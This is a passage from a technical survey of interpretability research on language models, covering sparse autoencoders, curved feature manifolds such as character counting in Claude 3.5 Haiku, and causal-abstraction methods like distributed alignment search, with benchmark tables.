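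The ConSDL method drops the encoder. For each input, it uses *sparse coding*, searching for a small set of dictionary entries that reconstructs the activations. It then corrects the strengths that the sparsity penalty has shrunk, updates the dictionary, and discourages near-duplicate entries from being active together. On 16 artificial datasets, it recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly, including where the usual SAEs failed.

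Choi and colleagues matched the entries from different runs one to one on two language models and two image models. With ConSDL, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six SAE designs, and the correlation between their activations was 0.78, compared with about 0.57. On cosine similarity, ConSDL beat the best competitor by only 1.9%, and on correlation by only 13.3%. In one image model, about 9,000 of 12,288 entries reappeared across runs with ConSDL, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

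This consistency didn't make concepts easier to read from a few entries. On the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, the average AUCs were:

| Dictionary | Pythia-160M, one latent | Pythia-160M, five latents | GPT-2 small, one latent | GPT-2 small, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
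| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Sparse coding also requires more computation for each reading, because without an encoder one entry can't be read on its own and the search has to run over the whole dictionary. All four models are small, with 768 activations per layer, and Choi and colleagues don't claim the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the shared entries are right. ConSDL still penalizes total activation, so absorption would still lower that penalty in the example with "short". Two runs could then produce matching dictionaries with the same gaps.

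### Nested dictionaries and larger ones

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs target absorption more directly, as Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) note in *AdaptiveK*. Each inner dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the outer latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the inner dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the outer one. If the S latent fires on "short", the inner dictionary misses only $t$, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. The inner reconstruction loss therefore penalizes the S latent for not firing, but this protection is lost if both latents are in the same inner dictionary.

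Matryoshka SAEs have shown small measured benefits for reading concepts. In the table above, one Matryoshka latent scores 0.02 higher than one ReLU latent on Pythia-160M and no higher on GPT-2 small. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, with Matryoshka the newest. Later designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on 3,200 artificial features, some much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%. Matryoshka found a few more of the moderately common features than the other two low-scoring designs, but missed some of the most common.

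*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* presents the more optimistic view that many of these problems come from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. In it, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger one, so most of these features didn't vanish through splitting.

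They also followed a latent for inputs that begin with "a". The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which the best "a" latent fired:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by the number of latents available. A dictionary with room for only one latent learns a blend that fires for the whole family. With room for a few, it learns separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which includes the direction for "a", so the general latent no longer fires in those cases. With enough latents, it can represent both the general concept and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per text as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents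 was the main cause.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries, but the two results may be compatible. A penalty on total activation favors absorption at any dictionary size, whereas a TopK dictionary gains nothing from turning off a latent if it has room for more active latents. The TopK-style SAE that showed absorption in their small experiment had no such room, since it allowed an average of two active latents when slightly more than two concepts were present. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their theory on residual streams, where the latent for S missed "short".

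## Characters in a line, a concept that lies along a curve

Most of the concepts so far are either present or absent, like a plural subject or an S at the start of a word. Others have many values in a fixed order, such as a temperature, a year or the number of characters in a line of text. Such a concept can lie along a curve in the network's activations, and the number of directions can then differ considerably from the number of latents.

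Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). Much of the text that models train on, such as source code and old emails, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To continue such text, a model has to break lines in the right places, but it receives only tokens, with no information about their length. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. If the element were tin, the line would have 46 characters and the word would fit.

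### Six directions and ten features

The team wrapped ordinary prose at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, giving 150 vectors. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six of these directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

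Researchers call such a curve a *feature manifold*. It has one intrinsic dimension, because the count alone is enough to locate a point on it, but it bends through six dimensions. Similarly, a spiral staircase takes up three dimensions, but the step number is enough to locate someone on it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because it is still unclear whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

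Ten features track the number of characters in the line, out of a dictionary of 10 million learned by a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve closely from these ten features alone, with slight kinks.

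They also tested whether Haiku uses the curve. Removing its main directions from one early layer greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they edited the last two tokens in three adjacent layers, subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they edited only the six-dimensional part.

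Decoding the count takes less, since a single linear probe explained 98.5% of its variation ($R^2$ = 0.985). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the probe's typical error would be about five characters. The team got about the same error from a classifier with a separate direction for each of the 150 counts. One direction is therefore enough to read the count fairly well, but the model doesn't necessarily store the count along one direction.

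### Why a straight line won't do

On a straight line, neighboring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. With equal gaps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, which removes much of the difference in length. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would also separate them, but it would take 150 dimensions.

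A curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares tokens using dot products. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ each lay on a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give the same product, 2,100, as a count of 20 and a width of 105, but the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 85.

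Now suppose that both lie on a circle of radius 1, with 2° per character. Their dot product is

$$\cos\bigl(2^\circ (k - i)\bigr),$$

which depends only on the number of characters left. It is 0.96 for the first line and −0.98 for the second. Rotating one circle by $2\varepsilon$ degrees before the comparison moves the peak to lines with $\varepsilon$ characters left, and a matrix can do this.

One circle gives a blunt peak, since an error of 8 characters only lowers the dot product from 1 to 0.96. Adding two circles of equal weight that turn two and three times as fast brings the total to six dimensions, and the same error then lowers the dot product to 0.83. Haiku's curve is close to such a combination, because circles of different speeds explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

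In Haiku, the vectors for nearby character counts are similar, those for more distant counts point partly in opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern of interference "ringing" and show that it results from packing many distinguishable points into a few dimensions, as interference does in superposition.

### Lining up the count with the width

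Haiku stores the width of each earlier line at its line-break token. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and earlier tokens' vectors by another, then takes in information mainly from the earlier tokens whose resulting vectors have the largest dot products with the current token's. One head's matrices turn the curves for character count and line width so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. The cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25 before this step, and rises to nearly 1 for the pairs that the head lines up.

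This head responds almost identically when 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku resolves the ambiguity by combining about three heads with different offsets. Their summed output follows a curve as the number of characters remaining changes, and two directions capture 92% of its variation. Editing only those two directions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The team placed such a boundary using averages in three dimensions, and it predicted the line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. Some of its errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word.

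Computing the character count takes more of the network than reading the count does. Five attention heads in the first layer give an estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise it to 0.97. The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added.

This account also led to the correct prediction that inserting "@@" into the aluminum text would disrupt the line break. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks the start of a passage in listings of code changes. Of 180 two-character insertions, most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, and the disruptive ones were mostly code symbols.

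Finding the curve was much harder than reading it. The team first tried probes and interventions without the dictionary and made little progress, because they looked for one-dimensional quantities and didn't separate the count from the line width. They found the right quantities with the help of the learned features. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the team could tell them apart only by testing them on the specially wrapped text.

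### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on text wrapped at 150 characters. In six models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation among the averages, compared with 79% in GPT-2. Size alone didn't determine how well a model predicted line breaks. Pythia-410M predicted 64% of them, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted 20%. T-Tech attributes this gap mainly to differences in training text.

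In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues removed the three directions from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, which sharply increased its line-breaking errors. Removing three random directions had little effect. They then trained the model only to bring its curve closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error to just 12.9, so most of the improvement depended on changes outside the helix.

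### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found curved layouts for concepts that repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle. They call a concept irreducibly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might.

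Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to a new position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

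The points between two days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday's position towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant words such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activations along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

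### Sharing out the latents

A dictionary can cover a curve with a few latents that each respond to a long stretch, or with many that each respond to a short one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how this affects the other concepts. They assume that each latent serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. (Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second.) Training then amounts to choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each concept $i$ so as to

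$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

Here $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss when it occurs, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. A yes-or-no concept needs only one latent, so a second would not reduce its loss. If all concepts were like this, the dictionary would cover the $N$ most common ones, which fits the frequency threshold in Claude's dictionaries.

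Each additional latent on a curve can lower the loss a little further. Suppose a curve is present in 1% of activations and its loss with $n$ latents is $n^{-0.2}$. Another latent then lowers the average loss by about $0.01 \times 0.2 \times n^{-1.2}$. A latent for a yes-or-no concept that occurs once in 10 million activations lowers it by at most one ten-millionth. Training therefore favours adding latents to the curve until it has about 3,800.

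For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that every concept's loss is $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives each concept latents in proportion to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, which leads to two regimes:

| Regime | Concepts found with $N$ latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | Proportional to $N$ | Proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ |
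| $\beta < \alpha$ | Proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | Proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ |

In the first regime, the number of concepts found grows as fast as the number of latents. In the second, a growing share of the latents goes to common curves. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve and all the others were yes-or-no concepts. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million latents went to the curve. The loss falls as a power law in both regimes, so a smooth scaling law like GPT-4's can't be used to tell which regime a dictionary is in.

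### Which regime are real dictionaries in?

Michaud and colleagues don't settle this, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of most curves. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents in some Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents from −0.57 to −0.74. From this they infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless regime. The estimate is weak in any case, because absorption and the splitting of curves both change how often latents fire.

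To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On the surfaces of some high-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Distance from the centre corresponds to how strongly a concept is present, and the circles for days and months vary in this way. They consider this probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

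The character count is further evidence for this. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that all three divided the count into very similar ranges, so larger dictionaries did not keep cutting the curve into smaller pieces. Some splitting of another kind did occur, as three features covered the same stretch of the curve but responded differently to the line width. This is one curve, and others may behave differently.

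Bhalla and colleagues tested several curves in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs, selecting the most useful latents for each curve one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. On the curve for calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. A curve can be divided among latents in many ways, which may also help explain why SAEs with different random starting weights learn different latents. The results do not show that curves take up a larger share of the latents as the dictionary grows.

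*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. The dimension and curvature of a whole layer's activations helped predict how quickly reconstruction error fell as dictionary size grew. This supports the idea that geometry affects scaling, but it doesn't show which regime the dictionaries are in.

For a graded concept, the number of latents depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides the curve. In Llama, three directions account for 97% of the variation among the averages for different character counts, while the 20 latents that vary most with the count peak at counts across almost the whole range. Someone who found only Haiku's feature for 35 to 55 characters might conclude that the model detects medium-length lines, and would miss that it tracks the count throughout the line.

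## A running sum and the subspace that carries it

Gurnee and colleagues changed where Haiku broke a line by replacing the part of its activations that encodes the character count. *Causal abstraction* uses such replacements to test a simple model of how the network might solve a whole task. This model has named variables and predicts an exact answer for each replacement.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested several simple models of addition. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, until it could add any three whole numbers from 1 to 10, given prompts like "2+3+4=". Most people would add two of the numbers and then the third. GPT-2 might do the same, but we can't tell from its correct answers.

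### Swapping part of one sum into another

Call the three numbers X, Y and Z. In one simple model, an intermediate variable holds X + Y, and the answer is that variable plus Z. To look for the variable in the network, Pîslar and colleagues used *interchange interventions*, which work like this:

1. Run the network on a *base* prompt, such as "2+3+4=", and on a *source* prompt, such as "3+5+8=".
2. Copy part of the activations at one layer from the source run into the base run.
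3. Let the base run continue from there and read its answer.

If the copied part carries X + Y and nothing else, the network now has 8 from the source and 4 from the base, so it should answer 12 instead of 9. Other simple models predict other answers:

| Carried by the copied part | Value from the source | Left from the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 and 4 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 2 and 4 | 11 |
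| X + Y | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Z | 8 | 2 and 3 | 13 |
| X + Z | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Y + Z | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 | Nothing | 16 |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives exactly the answer the simple model predicts.

### Rotating before the swap

The test depends on which part of the activations the researcher copies. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network to show why copying single neurons can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8.

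| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: inputs 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source: inputs 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with neuron 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the first input's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Changing the first input to 1 should make the answer "true". We can get this answer by undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back. Copying neuron 1 doesn't work, because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs.

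*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. It swaps a subspace of $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is chosen in advance:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^\top \bigl(R\,h_{\text{source}} - R\,h_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The $k$ rows of $R$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, so $Rh$ gives $k$ readings of $h$, one along each row. The formula replaces the base's readings with the source's and leaves the component of the base perpendicular to the rows unchanged. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after the swap match the simple model's predictions as closely as possible.

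The swap depends only on the subspace as a whole, so rotating the $k$ directions among themselves doesn't change it, and no single direction has to mean anything. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a more general result of this kind, that the stable units to intervene on are whole blocks of coordinates rather than the coordinates inside them.

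### Where GPT-2 adds the numbers

Pîslar and colleagues applied DAS to the residual stream after each layer. The prompt has six tokens, so the stream holds 6 × 768 = 4,608 activations at that point. They tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions and found stable results across the three sizes. The largest is 5.6% of the stream and the smallest 1.4%. (They also describe the stream as five tokens long, which would make the largest 6.7%.)

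Up to layer 4, they could swap X, Y and Z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. In between, the accuracies changed gradually, and no partial sum fitted perfectly. X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not Z. Z on its own also fitted comparatively well in these layers, as expected if the network adds X and Y first.

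Swapping the complete sum worked perfectly at every layer, even the first, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 adds the numbers in its first layer. A subspace that carries X, Y and Z separately also passes the test, because copying all three produces the source's answer. A successful swap of X + Y could also come from a subspace that holds X and Y separately. The better evidence that GPT-2 has combined X and Y is that they become harder to swap on their own.

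Geiger and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but they could split the subspace into separate representations of the two words. They also studied a different network, trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The match was again perfect, but they could not split the subspaces for "these two are equal" into representations of the individual objects, so this network, unlike the language model, seems to have computed its variable.

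For X + Y, 64 dimensions is an upper limit on what a reader needs, because Pîslar and colleagues didn't try smaller subspaces for that sum. The sum takes only 19 different values, so a much smaller subspace might be enough. Finding the subspace took much more work than reading it. Each search used 256,000 training pairs, and each simple model needed 36 searches, one for every combination of layer and subspace size. A program can generate the pairs and their predicted answers, so nobody had to label them by hand, but someone had to propose the simple model first.

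### Prices and cities

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a price lies within a given range, which a simple model can solve with two yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the range. Ordinary DAS requires a manual search for the right number of dimensions, but *Boundless* DAS learns this number by giving each rotated coordinate a weight that determines how much of it comes from the source. During training, the weights move towards all or nothing, which determines the size of the subspace.

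The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can find a subspace that controls one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without changing others, such as its country and language. For example, a model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe". If a swap copies only the continent from Tokyo into Paris, the answer should change to "Asia", but Paris should keep its country and language. Finding such a subspace is difficult because a city's attributes are correlated.

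*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a version of RAVEL and several other tasks. Two of these involve the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in two-digit addition. In 36 + 47 = 83, the ones digits add to 13, so 1 carries over to the tens. There is no carry in 12 + 25, so swapping its carry value into the first problem should change the answer to 73.

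Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published standings in November 2025. These are the interchange accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, at each method's best layer:

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Option position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 | 68 |
| Selected coordinates | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 73 |
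| Selected SAE latents | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 65 |
| A subspace (DAS) | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 | 91 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 89 | 79 | 79 | 65 | – |
| DAS with a small neural network | 89 | 78 | 79 | – | 94 |

DAS beat the SAE latents on all five variables, though it had the advantage of being trained on each variable directly. The last two rows come from one team, which improved on DAS by 6 to 15 points for cities. The leaderboard is still open, so later entries may have changed the order.

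Even the best methods therefore fail on about a fifth of the swaps for a city's country or language. Arad and colleagues also warn that the gains from nonlinear methods need further checks, because a flexible enough method might find a variable that the model doesn't have.

### Any network, any algorithm

This warning comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS rotates the activations into new coordinates before a swap and converts them back afterwards. The definition of causal abstraction requires only that this conversion, called the *alignment map*, be reversible, so it doesn't have to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it.

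In the running sum, for example, if the activations differ for every prompt, a flexible map can identify "2+3+4=" from its activations, compute 2 + 3 itself and store 5 in one of its coordinates. When the swap replaces the 5 with an 8, the map can convert the result back into activations that make the network answer 12, such as ones very close to those for "3+5+4=". The network then passes the test for X + Y even if it never adds X and Y, because the map has done the addition.

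The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and each layer must have activations that lead to every possible answer. The network needs enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. Finally, it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for the networks people study, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

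Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't solve the task. One task gave Pythia models texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. On the task about equal and unequal pairs, a small network with random weights reached over 80%.

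Control tasks revealed the same problem in probes, where a powerful enough probe learns the labels itself. Intervening on the network doesn't remove the problem, since a powerful enough map can learn the effects of the interventions too.

### Keeping the map linear

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. A rotation can't look up a prompt and calculate its partial sum, so the proof doesn't apply. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a complex nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. A linear map's score followed the model's accuracy more closely and approached perfect only in the fully trained model.

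Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason but say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. A linear search will also miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly, and such variables do occur in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case in a pretrained large language model. The circles for days and months don't count, because each lies within a linear subspace.

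Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes subspaces that pass the swap test by combining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output.

Suppose a network's first activation is 2 if the subject of a sentence is a woman and −2 if it is a man, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second activation determines the verb, which is plural if the activation is positive and singular otherwise. The activations are (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman", so both get a singular verb. The diagonal direction measures the sum of the two activations, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. If we replace the man's sum with the woman's by moving along the diagonal, each activation rises by 2, which gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender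 controls the verb's number, although the network never uses gender.

A rotation is enough in this example. It might not be if the gender signal were weaker, but a linear map that can also stretch directions could amplify the signal. Sutter and colleagues found a false link of this kind between gender and verb number in a real Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a stretch of just two dimensions.

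They found another two-dimensional subspace for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of map controlled the carry much better than a rotation did. But removing these two dimensions from the activations lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1%. The model hardly needs this subspace to add, although other parts may have compensated for the loss. The carry is one of the benchmark's variables, so a better score on it doesn't prove that a method has found the variable the model uses.

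Sutter and colleagues suggest moving activations to different places in the subspace and plotting the resulting answers. In the genuine link between subject and verb number, singular inputs already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural inputs in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the direction that changes the answer.

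### Controls and new contexts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combine several defences. They gave three language models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They then used DAS to look for a subspace that determines which colour the model gives for the cup. In Qwen2.5-3B, four dimensions or fewer were enough to control the answer fully.

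They kept the map linear and counted only how much more control the learned subspace had than random ones. This comparison rules out the possibility that any swap of the same size would work. It doesn't rule out that the learned subspace is parasitic, since a parasitic subspace would also do better than a random one.

Testing a subspace on new kinds of context is more demanding. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a painting, and applied it to others, such as a person's beliefs, the past or a hypothetical situation. It also controlled the answers in those contexts, well above the random level in all three model families. An accidental link between two directions is less likely to persist across contexts, though it could if the model uses both directions in every kind of context.

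The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was also low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on held-out examples is therefore not enough if they resemble the training examples. The same concern applies to the sums, because there are only a million possible pairs of base and source prompts, and the 256,000 training pairs could cover up to about a quarter of them.

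### Sorting the inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, the simple model might be right for some inputs and wrong for others, or slightly wrong for all. Pîslar and colleagues therefore divided the inputs among several simple models. They tested swaps between every pair of inputs and assigned each model the largest group they could find in which the swaps worked well enough. They assigned the remaining inputs to a model that specifies no intermediate steps.

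They also tried this on a GPT-2 trained to evaluate logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no single variable accounted for more than half of the inputs, but one pair accounted for 75% and another for 88%. Some gain is automatic, because a pair covers at least as many inputs as its better member. The result would be more convincing if a rule could predict which variable applies to a new input.

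Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added such a rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They look for a group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs can be swapped successfully in both directions, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

A version of DAS designed to separate attributes had an accuracy of only 14.3% on new examples for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B. When both cities came from the same group, either English-speaking or Spanish-speaking, accuracy was about 98%. But swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so even a swap with no effect would count as correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few common languages and doesn't represent language in general.

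Their other example with a pretrained model is better evidence that a simple model can hold for only some inputs. Gemma 2 2B read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and was then asked a question such as "Who filled a cup?" In the simple model, Gemma finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps between different positions should therefore change the answer, and they mostly did for the first three statements and the last one, but not for the six in between. A rule based on position alone selected new inputs on which 90% of the swaps worked. A classifier using SAE latents raised this to 98%.

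## The cases compared, and how the cost grows with model size

Across the eight cases, the amount that had to be inspected or searched ranged from one neuron to 34 million latents. The table lists what someone inspects once they know where to look separately from the work of finding that place.

| Concept | Model | Method | Inspected | Strength of recovery | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
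| French text; "social security" | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | Sparse probe | One neuron; three neurons | Decodes both, nearly isolates French | 10,000 labelled snippets for "social security" |
| Truth of a statement | Qwen2.5-7B | Linear probe on one token | 3,584 activations | Decodes | Up to a million labels |
| Singular or plural | GPT-2 large | LEACE | One direction across 1,280 activations | Decodes in part, controls | Labelled texts and a formula |
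| Singular or plural | Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution | About 200 neuron activations | Controls | 300 sentence pairs per template |
| A London borough | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoder | One latent, for about 60% of boroughs | Isolates, by a loose test | A dictionary of 34 million latents |
| First letter S | Gemma 2-2B | Sparse autoencoder | One latent | Decodes with gaps, controls in part | A public dictionary and a labelled probe |
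| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Averages and learned features | Six directions or ten features | Controls | Text wrapped at 28 widths, a dictionary of 10 million features |
| Sum of two numbers out of three | GPT-2 small | Distributed alignment search | 64 dimensions across 4,608 activations | Controls in part | 256,000 generated pairs per search |

### Why the answers differ so much

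Much of the spread comes from counting different units. A direction and a latent each give one number, but computing that number takes a whole layer's activations. French takes 1 activation, the verb circuit about 200, the truth probe 3,584 and the partial sum 4,608. The 34 million latents count toward finding a borough, not reading it.

One concept can have several correct counts. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found an attention head that writes the subject's number along a single direction. Downstream neurons read that direction and promote plural verbs when their activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Since many neurons can read the same direction, a count of one direction is consistent with a count of 200 neurons.

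For the same task, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduced Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set of components, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons. Comparing the Pythia and Llama counts shows little about how the number of neurons needed for agreement grows with model size. Llama is eight times as large and its count is ten times as high, but the two counts were made differently. The Pythia count comes from a search for a small circuit and excludes another head and some neurons known to carry the signal, while the Llama count includes the same neuron again at each token position.

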